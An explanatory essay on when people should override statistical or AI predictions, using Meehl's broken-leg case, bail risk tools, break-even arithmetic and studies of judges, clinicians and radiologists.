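# When people should override automated predictions: novel situations, different values and routine cases

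## What an override is and why people make one

An override is a person's decision to act against the recommendation of a formula or computer system. Courts, hospitals, schools and insurers use these tools to predict what people will do or what will happen to them, and often let a person decide differently. Psychologists were already arguing in the 1940s about when people should trust their own judgment over a statistical table. The best-known example in that argument comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954.

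A formula gives a professor a 0.90 chance of going to the cinema tonight, because the professor has gone on nine Fridays out of ten. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who hears this would lower the chance to almost zero, but the formula could not have allowed for it because the record of Fridays includes no broken legs. A "broken-leg case" now means any case in which a rare, plain fact missing from the formula makes its prediction worthless.

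The professor's 0.90 is an actuarial prediction, which means that a fixed rule produces it from recorded past cases, without anyone using judgment to combine the data. Such a rule can be very simple. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes one that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built for the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points went on to commit another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht remarks that people called rules like this machine learning a decade ago and call them AI today.

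A navigation app makes an actuarial prediction when it uses past trips to estimate that the drive to work will take 35 minutes. A driver who takes the back road anyway overrides it. On an ordinary Tuesday, the trip is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the cases used to build the system. On the morning of a marathon that closes half the city centre, the trip is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from those cases in a way that can make the prediction unreliable. Every trip differs from earlier ones in some way, but most differences, such as the colour of the car, don't make the prediction less reliable and so don't make the trip out-of-distribution.

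### One bail recommendation, overridden for three reasons

In the United States, a judge decides within days of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The hearing typically takes about five minutes, as Esthappan found in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). Many judges see a risk score, and one widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment. According to *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, the tool uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the arrest, and six facts about past convictions, jail sentences and missed court dates. Weighted sums of these factors give two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A local framework then turns the scores into a recommendation.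 At the time of the paper's interviews, this could range from detention to release on a promise to return, but the newer guidelines no longer recommend detention.

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for burglary. He has another charge pending and has missed two court dates. His scores are high, and the framework recommends detention. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 past defendants with his scores missed court or were arrested again.

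In a routine override, a person second-guesses the system's prediction in an in-distribution case, meaning one similar to those the system was trained on. For example, a judge in an ordinary case watches a defendant speak, finds him steady and sorry, and decides that his risk score is too high. The judge expects him to do better than his record suggests, and releases him.

Another judge learns from a hospital letter that the defendant had a stroke after his arrest and is now paralysed. He can no longer commit burglary, whatever his record, and he will attend his hearings by video from the ward. The data used to build the tool include no defendants like him. Releasing him is a novelty override, which a person makes because the case is out-of-distribution or because the system's inputs are wrong.

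A judge who accepts the 40 percent figure may still release him. Jailing 100 such people would mean jailing 60 who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, and no court has yet convicted any of them of the current charge. If the judge releases him because that harm seems too great, the decision is a value override, which means the person rejects the system's goal or the way it weighs harms, whether or not the prediction is accurate.

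All three judges release the same man, so a court that only counted overrides could not distinguish their decisions. But each decision needs a different justification. The judge who trusted an impression needs evidence that such impressions predict better than the score. The judge with the hospital letter is justified if the letter is true. The third judge never questioned the accuracy of the 60, so evidence about accuracy cannot settle that dispute.

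Value overrides can also favour detention. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with bail tools, most of them in Virginia, where the pretrial officers who prepare the scores may override the recommendation. One officer would not recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user because she thought the person would end up "right back here or dead". Bail tools generally count a new arrest or a missed hearing as failure, and she also counted harm to the defendant. Riley points out that another officer with the same worry might recommend release with drug counselling.

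### Private information and wrong inputs

Two kinds of cases are borderline between these categories. In one, the person has private information (facts the system lacks), but the case is otherwise ordinary. The judges whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed wanted to know about addiction, housing and mental illness, and in domestic violence cases they wanted the victim's statement. The tool's nine factors include none of these. They also exclude juvenile records, because the tool uses only adult criminal history, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

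An override based on such a fact is still a routine override. The tool has no entry for homelessness or mental illness, but plenty of past defendants were homeless or mentally ill, and their outcomes are already part of the 40 percent. Learning that this defendant is homeless may move his own chance some way above or below that average, but it doesn't make the average worthless the way the stroke does. So the judge has a stronger reason to override than one who goes by an impression, but still has to know how far the fact moves the odds, and in which direction.

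The other borderline case is an ordinary defendant with a faulty file. If one of the missed court dates belongs to another man of the same name, the score is partly based on someone else's record. Errors can also be subtler. Riley met two officers in the same Virginia agency who defined employment differently. One required 20 hours of work a week, while the other required 30 and didn't count odd jobs, so the same defendant could get a different score depending on who did the interview. Acting against a score because its inputs are wrong counts as a novelty override, since here too the prediction doesn't fit the defendant. But a faulty file is easier to deal with than a broken leg, because someone can correct the entry and run the tool again, whereas the tool has no entry for a broken leg.

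People with access to a system's inputs can also override it while appearing to agree with it. One officer told Riley about changing the answers on employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change. The officer sometimes let the new answers stand. Riley classes this as an override too.

Some out-of-distribution cases are easy to spot because the tool's instructions name them. According to Utah Courts' definitions, the Public Safety Assessment is not intended for people charged with an offence while already incarcerated, such as an inmate who assaults an officer. Other cases are harder to judge. An officer told Riley about a defendant charged with arson who had no criminal record, calling it an "out-of-the-norm type situation" with no history to go on. The officer recommended release, as the tool did, but added a supervision plan.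 First arrests are common, and a tool can score a blank record, but first arrests for arson are much less common. If the blank record was all that troubled the officer, this was a false alarm, in which a person mistakes a routine case for a novel one.

### Mixed motives and unstated ones

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large courts and watched one of them at work, called Judge Garcia in the study. Garcia went through six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the next case, the defendant had a low risk score but faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold extra rounds. Garcia interrupted the public defender to order detention and explained that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

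That explanation can mean several things. The tool in Garcia's court had no input for weapons, so the magazine was private information, and perhaps it raises the chance of a new arrest. Or Garcia may have accepted that the chance was low but thought even a low chance was too much when the next offence might be a shooting, which would be a value override. Garcia may also have had little faith in the score. Most likely all three reasons played a part, and a person deciding in five minutes has no reason to separate them. Anyone judging the override does need to separate them, because the claim about the odds can be checked against records, unlike the claim about how much harm is acceptable.

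Some motives fit none of the three kinds well. Officers told Riley that they would refuse to recommend bail for people charged with rape or child sex offences, many of whom have no record, because of how a release would look or because a later crime might "come back on" them. Such an officer may accept the prediction and has found no new fact. This is a value override only in the weak sense that the officer gives extra weight to their own risk of blame. Virginia asks officers to justify each formal override to the court in a short paragraph, but probably few of those paragraphs mention how a release would look.

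Judges face similar pressures. In two of the four counties Esthappan studied, they stood for re-election, and many of the judges feared a newspaper story about a released defendant who hurts someone, whereas needless detention produces no such story. Esthappan found that judges cited the score when it protected them from criticism. When it didn't, they said "despite" the score and then assessed the case in moral terms. One judge admitted citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Esthappan also cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges overrode scores to make harsher decisions more often after an unrelated defendant who had been released was arrested for a violent crime.

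People can be honest about their reasons for a decision and still be wrong about them. DeMichele and colleagues discuss legal realism, an old school of legal thought which held that judges decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards. They think this is partly right, and that judges use both intuition and deliberation. Among the judges they interviewed, those who liked the tool most tended to use it to confirm what they had already decided.

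Statistics on judges' decisions are a useful but rough check on what judges say. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 defendants' cases at detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom. Judges often departed from the tool, and a defendant's current monitoring status and number of alleged offences helped predict when they would. Neither is among the tool's nine factors, so the judges may have been using information the tool didn't have. But a person already under monitoring will often have a pending charge, which the tool does count, so the judges may have been counting the same fact twice.

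### How people compare with formulas in general

People override a formula in routine cases because they believe they can predict better than it does, and researchers have tested something close to that belief for almost a century. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduce the tally in Meehl's book. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they are selected, and in all but one the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, that little was known about the clinicians' skill, and that only five studies scored clinicians individually.

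Later and larger reviews had similar results. William Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 studies. By Recht's summary, the formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46 percent of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48 percent, and people were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 56 years of research and found statistical methods about 13 percent more accurate in their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), the newest review, covers only predictions of offending. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, risk tools did better than unaided judgment.

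Recht argues that the way the contest is scored nearly guarantees this result. Suppose a forecaster sees only what is in the table, and the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For the professor's ordinary Fridays, a forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is 0.09. The average penalty is 0.10 for a forecast of 1 and 0.13 for a forecast of 0.7. No forecast does better than the past rate of 0.9 if future Fridays resemble past ones. To improve on it, a person needs another fact that distinguishes some Fridays from others.

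Extra information has helped people predict less than one might expect. In one study that Meehl reviewed, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counsellors had the same two numbers, along with more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but they did no better than the clerk.

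These reviews compare people working alone with formulas working alone, but someone deciding whether to override a formula has already seen its prediction. How well people predict alone doesn't determine whether their overrides improve accuracy. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right. A person who would get only 60 right alone might override four of its wrong predictions and raise the total to 74. Another, who would get 70 right alone, might override four of its correct predictions and lower the total to 66. The reviews also measure only accuracy, so they have no bearing on value overrides.

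One study in Meehl's book came close to testing overrides. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who saw the actuarial prediction first still tended to make less accurate forecasts of their own, though the effect was only borderline statistically significant. The study also found a benefit, as counsellors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use the actuarial table.

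Meehl proposed recording each time a clinician insists that a case is different, and later counting how often those claims prove right. If the clinician is still right less often than the table in those cases, Meehl advised ignoring the clinician.

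## Working out when an override improves decisions

Overriding a yes-or-no prediction means switching to the other answer, which corrects the prediction if it was wrong but introduces an error if it was right. So if a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overrides help only when more than half of them prove right, which can be checked using Meehl's count of how often a clinician's exceptions are right.

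### The break-even rule

Suppose a system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and someone overrides 100 cases picked at random. The overrides would fix about 20 errors and spoil about 80 correct answers, so the number of correct decisions would fall from 800 to about 740. To break even, the system would have to be wrong in 50 of the 100 overridden cases, which is 2.5 times its overall error rate of 20 percent.

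Improving on a system's predictions by overriding them gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. If it is right 90 percent of the time, errors must be five times as common among the overridden cases as overall for the overrides to break even. If it is right 99 percent of the time, they must be 50 times as common. At 99 percent accuracy, the system makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, so 20 or more overrides cannot reduce the total number of errors, even if they correct all 10.

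Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, write the same accounting as a formula:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (share of overrides that fix an error − share that spoil a correct answer)

For the random overrides, this is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.8), or a loss of six percentage points. The formula also works when there are more than two possible answers. The one-half rule fails there because an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a doctor overrides 100 of a system's diagnoses, 55 of which were wrong, and finds the right diagnosis for 40 of those 55. The system was wrong in more than half of the cases, but the overrides still reduce the number of correct diagnoses, because they fix 40 and spoil 45.

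Ma and Zhang studied AI models rather than people. Three language models answered 150 competition mathematics questions, each taking a majority vote over 16 attempts. Each model then wrote eight programs to work out each answer, and the programs overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different one. Requiring five programs to agree fixed about 2.8 answers per 100 cases and spoiled 0.7. Requiring six fixed 2.6 and spoiled none. The gains in accuracy were similar, but the difference would matter in a hospital, where fixing one diagnosis and spoiling another would usually affect different patients.

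People's overrides can be much better than random and still add more errors than they fix. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 of every 100 cases, people disagreed with a correct AI, and they kept their own answer in 66 percent of those, overriding about 14 correct predictions. In another 13 cases, they disagreed with a wrong AI and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, correcting about 10 errors.

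By those figures, the AI was wrong in about 43 percent of the cases people overrode, nearly twice its overall error rate of 23 percent, so people had some sense of where it went wrong. But for their overrides to improve accuracy, the AI's error rate in those cases had to be a little more than twice its overall rate. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right in three or four more cases per 100. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI alone.

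Berger and colleagues also used people's unaided answers to simulate a stricter procedure. When the first person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The second person went against the AI in 29 percent of the disagreements where it was correct and 47 percent of those where it was wrong. Per 100 cases, the procedure spoiled about six correct answers and fixed about six wrong ones, so its accuracy was almost the same as the AI's alone.

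### Meehl's patient Jones

Meehl applied the same reasoning to a single patient, Jones. A formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of success, but a clinician who knows him wants to predict failure. To justify that, the clinician must place Jones in a subclass of patients who succeed less than half the time. If patients like Jones succeed 60 percent of the time, 0.75 is too high for him, but success is still the better prediction. Likewise, learning that a defendant is homeless changes a yes-or-no prediction only if it moves the probability across one half.

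The clinician also can't make this claim very often. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.75 and the score is accurate, so 75 of them succeed. A clinician who predicts failure for 40 of them is claiming that fewer than 20 of the 40 will succeed. More than 55 of the other 60 must then succeed, a rate of over 91 percent. That is possible only if the clinician can sort these patients far better than the formula does. If the others succeed at a more believable 80 percent, the clinician can make this claim about at most 16 of the 100.

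Feeling sure is a poor guide to whether Jones belongs in such a subclass, even for someone whose confidence is usually justified. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 95 percent likely happen 95 percent of the time. Suppose a calibrated doctor is 95 percent sure in 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. The system agrees with her in 94 cases, and both are right in 93 of those. In the six cases where they disagree, she is right twice and the system four times. Her 95 percent accuracy comes mostly from easy cases where the system agrees with her, so overriding it whenever she is 95 percent sure would fix two errors and introduce four.

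Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate forecaster would alone, unless it practically always follows the same forecaster. The proof doesn't show how common those situations are. The rule can safely switch to another forecaster who is certain, because a calibrated forecaster who is certain is always right. So one safe arrangement is to let the system decide and have a person override only its obvious mistakes, such as a prediction that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema.

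When people are less than certain that an override is right, they need a record of how past disagreements turned out, which Meehl's tally would provide. The record would have to be long, because luck can easily produce a good result over a few cases. A clinician whose overrides were no more accurate than coin flips would still be right in at least 12 of 20 about a quarter of the time, but would be right in at least 120 of 200 less than once in 300 tries.

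### Rare novel cases and false alarms

Because novel cases are rare, the result of overriding predictions in cases that seem novel depends mostly on how often the person mistakes a routine case for a novel one. These overrides look safer than other kinds because the system does badly on cases that really are novel.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are novel and the rest are routine. The system is right in 30 percent of the novel cases and 80 percent of the routine ones. A person recognizes 90 percent of the novel cases, mistakes 5 percent of the routine ones for novel, and overrides the system whenever they judge a case to be novel.

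The person overrides nine novel cases. The system was wrong in 70 percent of them, so these overrides fix 6.3 errors and introduce 2.7. The person also overrides 5 percent of the 990 routine cases, or 49.5 cases. The system was wrong in only 20 percent of these, so these overrides fix 9.9 errors and introduce 39.6.

| | Cases overridden | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Net change in correct answers |
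|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel cases | 9 | 6.3 | 2.7 | +3.6 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 9.9 | 39.6 | −29.7 |
| Total | 58.5 | 16.2 | 42.3 | −26.1 |

The person catches nine out of ten novel cases but still causes about 26 more errors than the system would have made alone. Catching all ten would add only 0.4 correct answers. Reducing false alarms would help much more. Each false alarm loses 0.6 correct answers on average (0.8 spoiled minus 0.2 fixed), so the gain of 3.6 on novel cases offsets only six of them. Six out of 990 is a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 percent.

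The overrides could also be worthwhile if novel cases matter more than routine ones. The loss of 29.7 is about eight times the gain of 3.6, so a novel case would have to matter about eight times as much for the overrides to break even. This may be true where missing a novel case can kill a patient and an error on a routine case leads to an extra appointment. With the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the overrides would also break even if about 77 of the 1,000 cases were novel.

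The calculation assumes that false alarms are no more likely when the system is wrong than when it is right. If whatever makes a routine case look strange also makes it harder to predict, the loss is smaller. For example, if the system is wrong in 40 percent of the false alarms, the total loss falls from 26 correct answers to about six.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People with useful knowledge can still override the wrong predictions, partly because they often rely on the same evidence as the system. A judge who sees that a defendant missed two court dates may decide that the risk score is too low, forgetting that it already includes them.

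Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person has some information of their own, sees an AI's recommendation and combines the two. They show that the benefit of seeing the recommendation equals its value to someone who combined the two perfectly, minus a penalty for combining them badly. If the penalty is larger than that value, the person would decide better without the AI.

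One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. Among a million people, the doctor flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a flagged person has only a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence and err independently, they both flag 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones, and a person with both flags has an 83.1 percent chance of being ill. If they instead rely on the same shadow on the same X-ray and always flag the same people, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who mistook the AI's flag for independent confirmation would wrongly put the chance at 83.1 percent.

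In the main version of the model, the person and the AI estimate a number, and the penalty is the squared error. Each has seen some of a large pool of small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but treats them as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Accuracy enters as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues, τ_A that of the AI's clues, and T the sum of all three, then the person's average squared error with the AI's help is

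1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. The AI's help always reduces the person's error when λ is below one half, however weak the AI is, but a weak AI increases the person's error when λ is above one half.

The table shows the average squared error for three AIs when the person already has 60 percent of each AI's clues and both τ₀ and τ_H are 1.

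| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weakest AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, because it adds little new evidence and the person counts much of the old evidence twice. With the middle AI, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The strongest AI does better without the person, but only because the person combines the evidence badly. Someone who combined it correctly would improve on that AI, but only a little, because it already has 90 percent of the person's clues and only the other 10 percent can justify an override.

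In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists showed correlation neglect, meaning they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. They also gave the AI too little weight, a mistake that Amin and colleagues leave out of their model. Underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful, but correlation neglect can make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

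### Graded forecasts and missing outcomes

Many predictions are amounts, such as how much a customer will order next month. A person can override such a forecast by a little or a lot, and whether the override helps depends on how the organisation measures error.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a customer will order 100 tonnes more than the system forecasts, and otherwise the forecast is exact. If a salesperson leaves the forecast unchanged, the average error is 30 tonnes. Raising it by 30 tonnes makes the average error 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30, or 42 tonnes. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, show that with one customer, an adjustment like this reduces the average error only if the extra order is more than 50 percent likely, as in the yes-or-no rule. But if two such customers decide separately and only their total matters,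 the threshold falls to about 30 percent, because the chance that at least one of them orders more is then about one half.

The answer for the single customer is different if the company uses squared error. Raising the forecast by 30 tonnes cuts the average squared error from 3,000 to 2,100, and any increase of less than 60 tonnes reduces it. Raising the forecast by the full 100 tonnes increases the average to 7,000. So a hunch that is probably wrong can still justify a small adjustment if the company most wants to avoid large misses.

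Even reliable information may not improve a forecast. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen describe a salesperson who knows that a large order is coming but not in which month. If the order is equally likely to arrive in any of the next three months, adjusting all three forecasts by the same amount does not reduce the expected absolute error, though the factory may still want to know about the order.

In company records too, the effect of an adjustment depends on its size and direction. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 demand forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy.

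The one-half rule also fails when one error is worse than the other. A bail framework that recommends detention for defendants with a 40 percent chance of failure implies that detaining someone needlessly is less harmful than releasing someone who then fails. A judge who disagrees will have a different break-even point.

Even when people agree on how bad each kind of error is, they still have to find out whether the system was right, and an override can make that impossible. If a judge releases a defendant against the system's recommendation, court records will show whether he came back. But if the judge jails a defendant whom the system would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by having their five specialists assess every X-ray, but specialists can't establish from a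 jailed defendant's file whether he would have returned to court.

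## The record of people who override routine predictions

The early experiments on overrides used patients with established diagnoses, so no outcomes were missing. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed several of them in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). One used a rule that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had devised for telling psychosis from neurosis, then the two main classes of mental illness. The rule adds three of a patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, subtracts two others and compares the result with a cutoff. It gave the correct diagnosis for about 70 percent of patients. Goldberg and a colleague then showed the rule's result for each patient to a group of diagnosticians, some of them experts, who were told the rule's overall accuracy and were free to follow or ignore it. Most improved a little, but none reached 70 percent, so all of them would have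 done better by always following the rule.

Leli and Filskov (1984) tested a rule that used intelligence-test results to detect progressive brain dysfunction. It was right for 83 percent of new patients. When clinicians saw the rule's result along with the test data, the experienced ones were right 75 percent of the time and the inexperienced ones 68 percent. The experienced group must therefore have overridden at least eight correct answers per 100 patients, and the inexperienced group at least 15. Both groups had been less accurate without the rule's result.

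Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions. When clinicians are free to depart from a rule, they introduce more errors than they correct. Dawes and his colleagues thought that clinicians who overrode the rule less often might do better than the rule alone, but nobody had tested this properly.

### Bail judges in one American city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides in a working court rather than in an experiment, where clinicians have little at stake and see only a file. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own risk tool, which used facts such as age, past arrests and pending charges to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk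 of a new arrest. The tool recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

Some judges release far more people than others, so comparing them by how many of those people miss court or are arrested again would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm's choices are the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of the judge's 80 miss court or are arrested again, and only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the judge chose less well than the algorithm.

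Comparing a judge's releases with those the algorithm would make at the same release rate separates routine overrides from one kind of value override. A judge who accepts the algorithm's predictions but thinks its cutoff jails too many people will release more defendants, starting with those just above the cutoff. The algorithm would release the same people at her rate, so the comparison will show no difference. It will show one only if she disagrees with the algorithm's predictions about who is risky.

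The selective labels problem arises here too, because the judge will have jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released nearly all the low-scoring defendants while others jailed many of them. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted the share of defendants below it that each judge released against the failure rate among those released. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The height of the line there is an estimate of the share of defendants below the cutoff who would fail if all of them were released. The estimate was 13.8 percent for the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants.

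This result depends more on the random assignment than on the straight line. Without random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point, which makes the algorithm look as bad as possible, 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

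Angelova and colleagues' main estimate is that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. This is an increase of about 15 percent, or about 300 more offences or missed court dates a year. They reported the same split between judges when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025.

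They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain than the 90 percent. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 40 percent or close to 100. But another of their results suggests that the judges as a group were no better than chance. Among the 83 percent of defendants who were released, 15.9 percent failed, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have failed if released, so the judges jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released. That 9 percent is rough, since it would rise to about 15 percent if the 14.7 percent estimate were one point higher.

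Other goals don't seem to explain the judges' results. A judge who cares mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. Bail is a good setting for this test because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, a judge may spare a young defendant for reasons unrelated to risk, and the same method would wrongly count that as a mistake.

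### What the better judges did differently

To learn what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The first contained judges who were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the second contained the rest. The first group's average misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. The second group's was 1.5 points below, although that group may include some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm.

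The better and worse groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool uses. Years of experience, a law degree and political party made no clear difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between them weren't just luck.

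The judges differed in how they used private information. Before each hearing, they read a report that included many facts the tool ignores, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and phone number, and sometimes a pretrial officer's concerns about mental illness or a threat to a victim. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to jail people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people an officer had raised concerns about, although both facts predict misconduct.

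In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on the defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less on race, when deciding whether to require money bail.

The better judges also set different conditions for release. The weaker judges required money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The better ones more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, the better judges may have succeeded by helping people rather than by predicting what they would do, and the comparison with the algorithm doesn't separate the two explanations.

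The facts in the reports also explain little of the better judges' advantage. The researchers trained a program to imitate these judges, using everything they could code from the reports. The program did about as well as the algorithm, whereas the judges did 1.5 points better. So the better judges either noticed something the researchers didn't record or combined the facts in ways the program missed.

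### A trial with a different result

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the risk tool. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. A judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in a random half of cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

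Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail significantly more often than the judge did. Bail was needless if the person would not have been arrested again after being released on a signature.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because the two teams compared different things. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations were generally harsher than the judge's decisions, and a harsher rule will impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the judge and the tool at the same release rate, so some of the judge's advantage may come from a better choice of how many people to release rather than better predictions about whom to release. Their own analysis supports this, since their preference for the judge depends on how bad needless bail is compared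 with a new arrest.

The trial does show that a court can't assume its tool would do better alone. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed comparisons of judges and risk tools and called the results mixed. They added that each result may reflect the particular tool studied.

### Raising and lowering offenders' risk levels

Prison and probation staff in Canada use a questionnaire called the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory to decide how closely to supervise an offender. The total score puts the offender in a risk category, but staff may choose a higher or lower one. Researchers can check whether the original or the adjusted category better predicts who reoffends.

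Researchers usually measure how well risk scores predict reoffending by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Scores assigned at random would have an AUC of 0.5, and scores that ranked people perfectly would have an AUC of 1.

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo found in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (2012) that, for sex offenders, the score alone had an AUC of 0.77 for any new offence and 0.74 for a new sexual offence. Staff raised risk levels much more often than they lowered them. Their changes made the predictions less accurate, especially for sex offenders, whose risk they raised too much. Only 3.73 percent of the sex offenders committed another recorded sexual offence, so an assessor who raises a sex offender's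 risk level for fear of one will usually be wrong.

Moving too many people into a higher risk category also makes a score less informative. Suppose 10 of 50 medium-risk men will reoffend, as will 25 of 50 high-risk men. If an officer moves all the medium-risk men up, the high-risk category will contain 100 men, 35 of whom will reoffend, and the category will no longer help identify which ones.

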